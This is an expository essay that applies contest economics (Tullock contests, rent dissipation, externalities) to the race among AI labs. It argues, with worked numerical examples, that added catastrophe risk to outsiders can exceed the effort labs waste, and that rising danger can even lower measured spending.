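# Wasted effort and added catastrophe risk as the costs of an AI race

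## Contests, races and two kinds of cost

An AI race is a competition among a few companies or states to be first to build more capable artificial intelligence. The companies at the front of the present race, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are usually called labs. Each expects a large reward for leading and has to spend heavily to stay near the lead. Economists study such situations as contests, which are competitions where every player spends effort it cannot recover and more effort improves the chance of winning a prize. Election campaigns and lawsuits over land are also contests in this sense.

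A race to build AI has two costs that are easily confused. One is the resources that labs put into getting ahead. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that scaling AI will take more than $7 trillion over five years. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five technology companies are on course to spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026 alone. The cost of racing is what labs spend only because their rivals are spending too, and neither figure isolates it. Data centres also serve paying customers, and some of this building would be worth doing even if there were only one lab in the world.

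The other cost is a higher risk of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, explains how haste could add to this risk. A lab divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them less likely to cause harm. A lab in a hurry can take computing power away from safety work. Even if it doesn't, it reaches each new level of capability sooner, and so with less knowledge of how to keep such a model under control.

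Some of the people who run the labs say they would rather go slower. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recall an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to get.

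The amount a lab spends is a poor guide to how much danger it creates. A lab that skips a month of safety tests spends less than a careful lab does, and may put far more people at risk. Labs and their investors pay for the chips, but a catastrophe would harm people who never entered the race and had nothing to gain from it.

### The Tullock contest

The standard model of a contest carries the name of the economist Gordon Tullock. Suppose that n players compete for a prize worth V. Player i spends effort x_i, and X is the total effort of all the players. In a Tullock contest of the simplest kind, a player's chance of winning is its share of the total, x_i/X. (If nobody spends anything, each player wins with probability 1/n.) The effort is gone whether the player wins or loses, so the player's expected payoff is

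V·x_i/X − x_i.

A raffle works the same way. Someone who buys 30 of the 100 tickets has a 30 percent chance of winning the prize and does not get the ticket money back. Each ticket bought also makes the other tickets worth a little less.

Economists predict how much the players will spend by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Corchón proves in *The theory of contests* that a broad class of contests among identical players, including this one, has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and that every player spends the same amount in it. Finding that amount takes four steps.

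1. Take one player and hold the others' combined effort fixed at Y, so that X = x_i + Y. One more unit of effort costs the player 1. It raises the chance of winning by Y/X², which is worth V·Y/X² in expected prize money.
2. The player goes on adding effort as long as the gain exceeds the cost, and stops where V·Y/X² = 1. (The gain shrinks as x_i grows, so the player has no reason to start again further up.)
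3. In equilibrium everyone spends the same amount x. Then Y = (n−1)x and X = nx, and the condition becomes V(n−1)x/(n²x²) = 1.
4. Solving for x gives x = V(n−1)/n². Multiplying by the n players gives X = V(n−1)/n.

With a prize worth 100, the formulas give these values:

| Players | Effort of each | Total effort | Expected payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
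| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

As more players join, each spends less but total spending rises. With ten players, total spending equals nine tenths of the prize's value.

The players would all be better off if they all put in less effort. If two players spent 5 each instead of 25, their odds would still be even and each could expect a payoff of 45. But against a rival who spends 5, a player does best by spending about 17, which gives it a 78 percent chance of winning the prize and raises its expected payoff to about 60. An agreement to spend less would therefore fail unless someone could enforce it, which is the difficulty Amodei pointed to.

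### Decisiveness

In the raffle, a player who spends twice as much as a rival is twice as likely to win as that rival. In real contests, the same lead can matter more or less than this. This is usually modeled by raising each effort to a power r, so that player i wins with probability x_i^r divided by the sum of everyone's x^r. The exponent measures decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small lead improves the chance of winning. If one of two players spends twice as much as the other, the bigger spender wins 67 percent of the time when r is 1 and 80 percent of the time when r is 2. When r is 0, effort makes no difference and the contest is a pure lottery. *From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2021) describes the other extreme, in which r grows without limit and the highest spender wins for certain. An AI race would be highly decisive if the first lab to reach some level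 of capability took nearly the whole market, and much less so if customers could easily switch to a later model.

The four steps go through as before, with an extra factor of r in the gain from effort. Each player spends rV(n−1)/n², and total effort is

X = rV(n−1)/n.

This holds only while r is at most n/(n−1), which is 2 for two players, 1.25 for five and about 1.11 for ten. The limit exists because players can choose to stay out. Each player wins with probability 1/n, so its expected prize is V/n. Subtracting its effort leaves V[n − r(n−1)]/n², which falls as r rises and reaches zero at r = n/(n−1). Above that point, the formula would have every player spend more than it can expect to win, so a player would do better by spending nothing.

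Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, worked out what happens past the limit when there are two players. With r = 3 and a prize of 100, the formula gives 75 for each player, or 150 in total, so each would lose 25 on average. Neither would accept that, but dropping out is not stable either, because the remaining player would then cut its effort to almost nothing, which would tempt the first one back in. The players end up choosing their effort at random from a range of amounts, and on average their combined spending never exceeds the prize. Laboratory evidence is consistent with this. Millner and Pratt had run the r = 3 contest for small sums of money, expecting from the formula that subjects would spend 150 percent of the prize, but they spent 84 percent. With r = 1, where the formula does apply, subjects spent 56 percent, slightly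 more than the predicted 50.

A theorem by Stergios Skaperdas, which Corchón reports, partly justifies using a power of effort rather than some other function. It shows that only the power form meets a handful of plausible conditions and gives the same odds whether effort is counted in dollars or in cents. One of the conditions is open to doubt. It requires that the relative odds among the remaining players stay the same if a player drops out, and Corchón constructs a sports league in which they don't. Not every model of an AI race uses the power form. In Gan's model, the labs' odds depend only on how many months one arrives ahead of another.

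### Rent dissipation

Economists often call the prize in a contest a rent. Rent dissipation is total spending on the contest divided by the prize's value (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022, *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*; Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*). In the basic Tullock contest with n players, dissipation equals (n−1)/n, which is 50 percent for two players, 80 percent for five and 90 percent for ten. With an exponent r, it equals r(n−1)/n and reaches 100 percent when r reaches its limit of n/(n−1).

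A high rate of dissipation does not always mean a high rate of waste. Corchón distinguishes contests that produce nothing of value to society, such as fights over monopoly rights, from those that produce something useful, such as research and development. A planner who cared about social welfare would stop many contests of the first kind and might subsidise many of the second. AI labs do research and development, so part of their spending on the race produces something other people want.

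### Harm to people outside the contest

An externality is a cost or benefit of someone's action that falls on others and that the actor does not count. Factory smoke is the textbook case. The raffle has an externality too, because each ticket bought lowers everyone else's chance of winning, but that harm affects only the players.

An AI catastrophe would harm both the players in the race and people outside it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts the ordinary externality, where a third party bears the whole cost, with a race to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking), where the same disaster strikes every player.

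The contrast in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is useful but a little too sharp, since a real catastrophe could both destroy what the labs were racing for and harm people who were not racing. Gan uses the term hazard externality for the part of the loss that falls on rival labs. With three equal labs, each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, because the other two bear the rest of the expected loss. No lab counts the harm to people with no stake in any lab.

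Hazard here means the rate at which the risk of catastrophe builds up, given that the catastrophe has not happened yet. One can measure it per month, or per unit of effort. Adding it up over the whole race gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the catastrophe probability, the chance that the race ends in disaster, is then

P = 1 − e^(−H).

In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of H = 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. The probability is below 12 percent because the last month's risk matters only if the first eleven months passed without a catastrophe. Cumulative hazard and probability are nearly equal when the hazard is low, but they diverge as it grows. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and doubling it raises the chance to about 94 percent.

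The Tullock contest has no term for harm to outsiders. When five teams compete for a prize of 100, as in the table, each spends 16, so total effort is 80 and rent dissipation is 80 percent. If the race also carries a 1 percent chance, P, of a disaster that spares the teams but causes everyone else a loss, L, of 100,000, the expected harm, P times L, is 1,000, more than twelve times the total effort. (The numbers are invented.) Yet each team's payoff is still V·x_i/X − x_i, which depends only on the prize and the teams' own effort, so each still spends 16 and rent dissipation is still 80 percent.

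If a disaster also destroyed the prize, the teams would have some reason to take care, though they still would not count L. A contest model with catastrophe risk has to include that incentive. In equilibrium, the players' expected spending cannot exceed the value of the prize, since they would do better to stay out, but the expected harm to outsiders can. Even a model made for AI can leave out this harm. Gan's benchmark is a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, and Gan notes that it omits losses outside the labs' stakes.

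Views differ on the costs of an AI race. One view is that the cost of any contest is the effort the players spend on it, so an AI race is costly insofar as the labs spend resources merely to outdo one another. Another is that the added risk of catastrophe is the larger cost, because a catastrophe could do harm worth many times the prize, much of it to people outside the race. A third is that more racing need not mean more danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change what competitors do. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), competition among the firms that buy access to AI models generally raises investment in safety.

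## The view that the cost of a contest is the effort spent on it

When money passes from one person to another, society as a whole is no poorer. Economists long applied this reasoning to monopolies. When a monopolist raises its price, it gains the extra money its customers pay. The only loss economists counted, called the deadweight loss, came from customers who stopped buying because the price was too high. By this measure, monopolies and tariffs looked almost harmless. One table, which Tullock later reproduced, put the cost of monopoly in the United States in 1929 at 0.07 percent of national product, and the cost of tariffs in Germany in 1958 at 0.18 percent.

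Figures like these prompted Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted 2008). *Rent Seeking* (Hillman and Long, 2017) retells the argument with theft as the clearest case. A successful theft moves money from the victim to the thief and leaves the total unchanged. The loss is the time and equipment that thieves, successful or not, spend on planning thefts when they could have done something useful instead. People who want monopoly profits or tariffs likewise spend resources on lobbying. *The Cost of Transfers* (Tullock, 1971) extended the argument to charity, bargaining, government redistribution and war, and added the resources people spend on keeping what they have.

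In *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, the legal scholar Richard Posner (1974) showed how much counting this effort could raise the estimated cost of monopoly. He took an earlier estimate that monopoly in American manufacturing raised prices by about 6 percent and caused a deadweight loss of at most 0.1 percent of national product. With a price rise of that size, the amount customers overpay is about 33 times the deadweight loss. If firms spend that whole sum on becoming monopolists, the total cost comes to 3.4 percent of national product. Posner did not trust this figure, because it rested on data about profits, and a firm that has paid full price for its monopoly will show only ordinary profits. The difference in scale matters more here than the exact figure. On this view, the profits that economists had dismissed as a mere transfer are a guide to the main loss.

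### Why the prize could stand in for the loss

Spending on a contest is hard to observe. Hillman and Long note that people who win privileges usually credit their own effort and competence, and seldom admit seeking favours. Posner adds that losers do most of the spending, on lobbying campaigns that fail or applications that regulators turn down. If ten firms with equal chances compete for a monopoly worth $1 million and each spends $100,000, together they spend the monopoly's full value. Someone who looked only at the winner would count a tenth of that.

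If total spending always equals the value of the prize, one can measure the loss by valuing the prize, without observing the spending. The economist Anne Krueger, who gave rent seeking its name, derived this result for import licences in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974). In her model, farmers grow food and traders exchange some of it for imports. The government limits imports, so the few people with licences to trade earn more than farmers do.

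Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose that farm work pays 10, that handling the permitted imports takes 100 traders, and that trade brings in 1,500. Those traders could have earned 1,000 on farms, so the licences are worth 500. People leave the farms to compete for licences until trade pays no better on average than farming, which happens when 150 people are sharing the 1,500. Fifty of them are surplus, since the same imports would have arrived without them. The food they would have grown is worth 50 times 10, or 500, exactly the value of the licences. (Krueger points out that the value of the licences overstates the lost food if each extra farmer would add less than the last.)

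This shortcut let Krueger estimate losses that nobody had measured directly. She valued rents of all kinds in India in 1964 at 7.3 percent of national income, and rents from import licences alone in Turkey in 1968 at about 15 percent of national product. Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, applied the same approximation to 1980–81. They included controls on capital, goods and labour markets as well as trade, and estimated 30 to 45 percent of national product. That would be a remarkably large loss, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that people spend the full value of a rent pursuing it.

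Posner defended that assumption by arguing that almost anyone can try for a monopoly, so newcomers keep entering until there is nothing left to gain. His argument is much less plausible when only a few players can compete. In the basic Tullock contest, two players together spend only half the value of the prize.

### Complete dissipation with few players

Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, showed that the shortcut can work with only a few contenders. They assumed an all-pay contest, in which whoever spends the most is certain to win and everyone loses what they spent. If a player's spending were predictable, a rival could win by spending slightly more. Players therefore have to be unpredictable, and Hillman and Samet worked out how they would choose what to spend.

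1. Let F(x) be the chance that a player spends x or less, and suppose that all n players choose at random in the same way.
2. A player who spends x wins if each of the other n−1 players spends less, which has probability F(x)^(n−1). The expected payoff is V·F(x)^(n−1) − x.
3. A player will choose at random only among amounts that pay equally well. Spending nothing pays zero, so every amount in the range must pay zero too. Hence F(x) = (x/V)^(1/(n−1)).
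4. The average of this distribution is V/n. Multiplying by the n players gives average total spending of V.

With two players competing for a prize of 100, each is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 100, so each spends 50 on average. With five players, the average is 20, but each player spends less than 6.25 half the time and occasionally spends nearly 100. Average total spending is 100 in both cases, and it stays at 100 if some potential players never take part, as long as at least two do.

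Hillman and Samet give two exceptions. Players who dislike risk spend less than the prize in total, and so do players who face a minimum stake, because sometimes nobody enters. If two players compete for a prize of 100 and each must stake at least 20 to enter, each stays out 20 percent of the time. Both therefore stay out 4 percent of the time, and total spending averages 96.

For a race among a handful of AI labs this is a useful result, but it holds only if the race is very decisive.

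Even in the all-pay contest, total spending equals the prize only on average. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries, in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* (1999), found that two players together spend more than the prize is worth in 50 percent of outcomes, and that this figure falls to 44 percent as the number of players grows without limit. With two players and a prize worth 100, each player's spending is spread evenly between 0 and 100, so the sum is as likely to be above 100 as below it. More than half the time, the sum is over a quarter above or below the value of the prize, so the shortcut of treating them as equal is imprecise for any single contest.

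Hillman and Long write that contestants must be emotional or irrational in some way to spend more than a rent is worth. That is true of average spending, but rational contestants can together spend more than the rent is worth in a particular contest. If AI labs turned out to have spent more than the market they were competing for was worth, each might still have made a sensible bet. Using the value of the prize to estimate spending therefore works better for an economy with thousands of contests, where the highs and lows cancel out, than for one very large race.

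### The Tullock paradox

Tullock came to doubt that people spend close to the full value of the rents they seek. Visible spending to win rents from governments is modest compared with the huge rents governments can hand out, a gap economists call the Tullock paradox. Leppälä (2021), in *A Partially Exclusive Rent-Seeking Contest*, reports that direct measures of spending, where they exist, are consistently lower than indirect ones.

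Hillman and Long describe two explanations that Tullock offered. One is that many rents go to groups, such as everyone in an industry, so each member is tempted to let the others do the lobbying. The other is that voters punish politicians who openly give money away, so politicians have to do it in roundabout ways. Tullock's example was bus drivers who drive nearly empty buses on routes that make no economic sense, when it would be cheaper to pay them more. The waste there is in running the buses, so it would not appear in any tally of lobbying.

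Other economists have looked for the answer in the contest itself. Dickson and colleagues list as possible explanations that players dislike risk, don't know how many rivals they have, or value the prize differently. Differences in value can matter a great deal. If the prize in a two-player raffle is worth 100 to one player and 25 to the other, they spend 16 and 4, for a total of 20. If both valued it at 100, they would spend 50 in total. The player who values the prize less has little reason to try hard, so the other doesn't need to either.

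These explanations seriously weaken the shortcut, but they weaken the view itself much less. Someone who holds that the cost of a contest is the effort spent on it can accept that contestants spend less effort than Krueger and Posner assumed.

Leppälä's own explanation of the paradox shows that a low rate of dissipation can be misleading. Lobby groups often want different things, such as a tariff on one product and a subsidy for another, and a government can grant several of them. In Leppälä's model, a group gets its favour if its lobbying performance, which depends partly on luck, is at least a set fraction of the best performance. Suppose ten groups each want a favour worth 100. If only the best performer succeeds, this is the ordinary ten-player raffle, with total spending of 90 and dissipation of 90 percent. Now suppose a group needs only a ninth of the best performance. On average five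 groups succeed, so the government hands out favours worth 500. Each group now has an even chance and finds it worthwhile to spend 25 instead of 9, so total spending rises to 250 even though dissipation falls to 50 percent.

Dissipation, the ratio of spending to the value of the prizes, has fallen from 90 percent to 50 percent, while the amount spent has nearly tripled. Judged by the ratio alone, the second contest would seem less wasteful. If several AI labs each win a profitable business, their total spending could likewise be very large but still a small share of the combined prizes. Leppälä's result is a reason to avoid using the ratio as a measure of waste, but not a reason to stop counting the effort itself.

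### Contests in which effort has side effects

The models so far assume that effort only affects who wins. Economists have relaxed this assumption too. Posner noted that when regulators kept air fares high, airlines competed by offering better service. This used up the extra profits, but passengers benefited, though by less than the service cost to provide. Patents are a stronger case, since the hope of a temporary monopoly encourages people to invent things.

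In a 1996 article, Chung let the prize grow with the players' total effort. Suppose the prize is worth 20 times the square root of total effort. Society then does best when total effort is 100, which creates a prize of 200 and a net gain of 100. Two players in a raffle would spend 225 to create a prize of 300, for a net gain of 75, and five players would spend 324 to create a prize of 360, for a net gain of 36. The players overspend because a player's extra effort both enlarges the prize and takes some of it from rivals. But the two players' 225 is not all a loss, because it creates a prize worth 300.

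Alexeev and Leitzel, also in 1996, studied the opposite case, which they called rent shrinking. Effort reduces the prize, as when two heirs fight over a family firm and neglect the business. Suppose a prize of 100 loses half a unit of value for every unit of effort. Each player's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so each expects to bear lost value equal to half of its own effort. Each player therefore acts as if a unit of effort reduced its payoff by 1.5 instead of 1. Two players respond by exerting 33 units of effort in total instead of 50, and the prize shrinks by about 17. The full loss is still 50, but counting only the players' effort would miss a third of it.

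The players in this example hold back only because the damage falls on something they hope to win. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers 2024) models research funding with side effects that fall on other people. Scientists compete for a grant worth v, and each unit of effort on an application costs the scientist c and has a side effect worth w to society. Myers is mainly interested in positive values of w, since writing a proposal can involve real scientific work. In a survey Myers cites, scientists said that about 38 percent of their time preparing proposals contributed directly to their scholarship.

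The net social cost of a unit of effort is c − w. Scientists ignore w when they decide how hard to work, so each puts in the same effort as before, v(n−1)/(cn²). If w is greater than c, society is better off with the competition than with a lottery that awards the grant at random. If w is smaller than c, the lottery is better because it requires no effort.

Myers also allows w to be negative, in which case effort does harm. Suppose five players compete for a prize of 100, c is 1, and each unit of effort also does damage worth 3 to people outside the contest, so w is −3. Each player still spends 16, for a total of 80. Since c − w is 4, the social cost is 4 times 80, or 320.

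| Side effect per unit of effort (w) | Total spending | Net social cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 80 | −40 (a gain) |
| 0.5 | 80 | 40 |
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| −3 | 80 | 320 |

Spending is 80 in every row, but it equals the social cost only in the row where w is zero. In the last row, counting only spending misses three quarters of the loss, and using the prize as an estimate gives 100, which is hardly better. With ten players, spending rises to 90 and the social cost to 360, so the gap between them is larger.

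Someone who holds that the cost is the effort could reasonably reply that economists always mean to value resources at what they are worth to society, so if effort does harm, each unit should count as 4 instead of 1. The arithmetic is then correct, but the figure of 4 has to come from evidence about the harm, because it can't be worked out from the prize, the number of players or the amount they spend. Using a single figure also assumes that damage rises in proportion to spending, which is doubtful when a lab can save money by skipping safety tests.

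### What the view gets right about AI races

AI labs duplicate one another's work. If five labs each pay to train a model of about the same ability, the public doesn't get five times the benefit of one model, just as Posner's ten firms spent a million dollars to settle which of them would have one monopoly. Labs also pay to finish sooner. A lab that finishes a model a month before a rival may win customers who would otherwise have gone to the rival, and most of its gain is then the rival's loss. Both are costs even if AI never harms anyone. Estimating how much of the labs' spending is wasted in these ways requires separate evidence.

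Treating this waste as the whole cost of the race assumes that the effort harms nobody outside it. The assumption was roughly true of the contests that Krueger and Posner wrote about. A businessman who travels to the capital to ask for an import licence wastes time and a fare, but the journey puts no one in danger. Tullock's list of contests also includes war, though, which kills people who had no part in starting it. In an AI race, the assumption holds only if labs can work faster without making a catastrophe more likely for everyone else.

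## The view that the larger cost of an AI race is added risk

Many writers on AI doubt that labs can do this. They think that a race makes a catastrophe more likely, and that the added danger costs the world more than the wasted effort does. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Racing raises the probability of a catastrophe, P, because teams push the technology harder or because they skimp on safety.
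2. Most of the loss in a catastrophe would fall on people who are not racing.
3. No racer pays for that part of the loss.
4. Therefore, what the racers spend understates what the race costs society.

The argument needs premise 3 because if racers paid for the danger they create, their spending would already include it. For example, if every lab had to buy insurance against all the harm it might do, the premiums would be part of its spending, so a total of the labs' spending would count the danger too.

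The conclusion is weaker than the view it is meant to support. It implies that spending doesn't capture the full cost of a race, but the rest could still be small. Showing that added risk is the larger cost also requires estimating how much danger each unit of effort adds and how much a catastrophe would destroy.

One of the fullest statements of the argument is the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of Australia's parliament. Leigh says that companies and states capture much of the gain from a powerful new technology but bear only a fraction of the possible loss. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk that AI causes human extinction, go further and call for governments to build the means to halt AI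 development. They consider the danger unacceptable whether companies race one another or the US government runs a race of its own.

### The case for each premise

Some writers make the first premise true by definition. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, assumes that racing means giving risk reduction a lower priority than building artificial general intelligence first, which implies that racing raises the risk. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models two countries that choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that, by definition, gives less priority to reducing risk. A sceptic could accept both definitions and still deny that real labs race in this sense.

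Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that competition pushes developers to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, before they have adequate ways to control it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race between the United States and China could start a war, which would be a catastrophe even if every AI system worked as intended.

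There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. This finding came from exploratory analysis, not a planned test. Players also risked only their own prospects, so the experiment didn't test whether they would be more or less careful if strangers stood to lose.

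The second premise follows almost directly from what these writers mean by a catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the word for events that kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. All AI lab staff together would be a tiny fraction of that number. Leigh argues that the people with the most to lose from extinction are those not yet born. This is disputable, because on some ethical views nobody is harmed by never coming into existence. But the premise doesn't depend on Leigh's claim, because nearly all of the 8 billion people alive today are also outside the race.

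Leigh points out that future people cannot vote, bargain or sue for damages. People alive today can sue, but they cannot recover more than a company owns, and after the worst catastrophes there might be no courts. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* says that causing a catastrophe is bad for business, but the harm reaches everyone, whichever firm caused it.

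Someone could accept all three premises and still want to race. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead, he said, nothing else would matter. On this view, Americans outside the labs have a stake in who wins, so they benefit from American effort in a way the three premises leave out. Katzke and Futerman reply that the reasons for racing are also reasons to fear the race. If superintelligence could defeat any army, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it. This is a good answer to someone who wants to race for superintelligence, but it has less force against someone who wants a more ordinary technological lead, which Katzke and Futerman treat as a separate aim.

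### Two ways that racing adds danger

In Leigh's lecture, dangerous capability raises the chance of extinction, and defensive capacity, such as research on controlling AI, lowers it. Racing labs can add danger by pushing capability up or by taking resources away from safety.

A race can lead developers to push a technology further than anyone otherwise would. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models AI as posing a similar danger. In the model, AI may destroy everyone if it reaches a certain level of power, but nobody knows what that level is, so each step beyond what is known to be safe carries some risk.

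A race can also add risk by bringing firms to the same level of capability sooner. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the hazard depends on how far the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. Safety improves at its own pace, so a given level of capability is more dangerous if firms reach it early. Gan divides the hazard into two parts, both of which safety research reduces. One builds up with every gain in capability, because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger model. The other builds up with every month that a capable model is in use.

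The other source of danger is that a team may skip precautions, or move resources from safety to speed, in order to win. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between safety and speed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how companies could all invest less in safety than they would like and yet keep roughly the same places in the race. Their position is like that of the two raffle players, who would both gain if both spent less. Gilson (2026), reporting on the work of the economist Charles Jones, writes that averting the worst risks requires diverting money from the AI race to safety research.

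Adding up spending can miss the risk that a race adds. When labs push ahead by spending more, the increase gives at least some warning of rising danger, but when they skimp on safety, total spending may give none. For example, if a lab with a budget of 100 cuts its safety spending from 20 to 5 and puts the difference into speed, it still spends 100. In a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the teams spend no effort and choose only how much safety to give up, so the whole cost of the race is risk.

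### A Tullock contest with catastrophe risk

The Tullock contest already includes effort, so pushing ahead is simple to add. The version below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published model, though similar models have been published. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, combines a Tullock contest with a chance of disaster that depends on the players' levels of safety. In Polborn's model, a player's choice of how far to push can affect both the odds of winning and the chance of catastrophe, and Polborn knew of no earlier contest model with this feature. Only the most reckless player's choice affects the risk in that model, whereas all the teams' effort affects it in the version below.

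Suppose that each unit of effort, by any team, adds a hazard of λ. The cumulative hazard is then λX, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−λX).

If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets the prize, V. If there is one, it destroys the prize, each team loses a further amount ℓ, and people outside the race lose L. The teams' effort is gone in either case. Team i's expected payoff is

e^(−λX)·V·x_i/X − (1 − e^(−λX))·ℓ − x_i.

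The outside loss, L, does not appear in this payoff because no racer bears it. Finding the equilibrium takes the same kind of steps as before.

1. One more unit of effort still raises the team's chance of winning by Y/X², where Y is the other teams' combined effort. The prize survives with probability e^(−λX), so the gain is worth e^(−λX)·V·Y/X².
2. The unit costs 1. It also lowers the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by λe^(−λX), which puts at risk the team's expected prize, V·x_i/X, and the further loss ℓ. The full cost is 1 + λe^(−λX)·(V·x_i/X + ℓ).
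3. The team stops where the gain equals the cost. Multiplying both by e^(λX) gives V·Y/X² = e^(λX) + λ(V·x_i/X + ℓ). The left side falls as the team adds effort and the right side rises, so there is only one stopping point.
4. In equilibrium every team spends X/n, so Y = (n−1)X/n. The condition becomes

V(n−1)/(nX) = e^(λX) + λ(V/n + ℓ).

If λ is 0, the right side equals 1 and total effort is V(n−1)/n, as in the ordinary contest. When λ is positive, the right side is greater than 1, so total effort is lower. The term e^(λX) appears because teams spend their effort whether or not the prize survives. The other term is the part of the added danger that a team bears itself.

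No simple formula gives X, but a calculator finds it quickly. With V = 100, λ = 0.002, ℓ = 0 and an outside loss of L = 10,000, the results are:

| Teams | Total effort if λ = 0 | Total effort if λ = 0.002 | Catastrophe probability | Expected outside loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 42 | 8.1% | 807 |
| 5 | 80 | 68 | 12.6% | 1,263 |
| 10 | 90 | 76 | 14.1% | 1,410 |

Going from two teams to ten adds about 34 to total effort and about 600 to the expected outside loss, so an economist who counted only effort would find about a twentieth of the added cost. Counting the expected loss of the prize as well would add only 6, as it rises from about 8 to about 14.

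### When the added harm exceeds the wasted effort

When risk is low, P = 1 − e^(−λX) is close to λX, so the expected outside loss, PL, is about λLX. This exceeds the wasted effort, X, when λL is above 1.

In the example, λL is 20, but the actual ratio of added harm to added effort is about 18 because the approximation overstates the harm as risk grows. More exactly, one more unit of effort adds λL·e^(−λX) of expected harm.

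Neither the number of teams nor the value of the prize enters this rule. If a unit of effort is $1 billion, then λ = 0.002 means that each extra billion adds about 0.2 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. The harm then exceeds the waste if a catastrophe would cost outsiders more than about $500 billion. (Real values of λ and L are much harder to pin down.)

When risk is low, the contest closely resembles Myers's, with λL as the damage that each unit of effort does to outsiders. But players here respond to the danger because they would lose the prize in a catastrophe, whereas players in Myers's contest put in the same effort however much it harms others.

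### Less effort and more harm

That response can make one measure of cost rise while the other falls. Suppose that ten teams are racing and λ, the danger per unit of effort, doubles, either because the technology turns out to be more dangerous or because all the teams drop some precautions.

| Hazard per unit of effort (λ) | Total effort | Rent dissipation | Catastrophe probability | Expected outside loss |
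|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 76 | 76% | 14.1% | 1,410 |
| 0.004 | 67 | 67% | 23.5% | 2,346 |
| 0.02 | 38 | 38% | 53.5% | 5,350 |

Doubling λ cuts effort by about 12 percent, from 76 to 67, but raises the probability of catastrophe from about 14 percent to 23.5 percent. Multiplying λ by ten halves effort and raises the probability of catastrophe above 50 percent, so the most dangerous of these races looks the least wasteful by the usual measure.

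In Leppälä's lobbying contest, measuring effort directly corrected the error that came from measuring dissipation. This does not help here, because dissipation and effort both fall while the harm increases.

The same thing happens with any number of teams, any prize and any nonnegative ℓ. Both parts of the proof use the equilibrium condition.

1. *Effort falls.* At any given X, a higher λ raises the right side of V(n−1)/(nX) = e^(λX) + λ(V/n + ℓ) and leaves the left side unchanged. The left side falls with X and the right side rises, so the two now meet at a lower X.
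2. *Risk rises.* Write H for the cumulative hazard, λX. Replace X with H/λ in the condition and divide both sides by λ. This gives V(n−1)/(nH) = e^H/λ + V/n + ℓ. At any given H, a higher λ lowers the right side and leaves the left side unchanged, so the two now meet at a higher H. Since P = 1 − e^(−H), the probability of catastrophe goes up.

The teams don't hold back enough to keep the risk constant. Suppose that λ doubles and they halve their effort, which leaves P unchanged. With half as much effort in the contest, one more unit adds twice as much as before to a team's chance of winning. It also does twice as much to endanger what the team stands to lose, but it still costs only 1. More effort is now worth its cost, so the teams raise their effort above half the old level, and P ends up higher than it was before λ doubled.

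As λ grows without limit, total effort shrinks towards zero, and with it the waste, but the cumulative hazard approaches V(n−1)/(V + nℓ). For two teams that stand to lose only the prize, this limit equals 1, which means a 63 percent chance of catastrophe.

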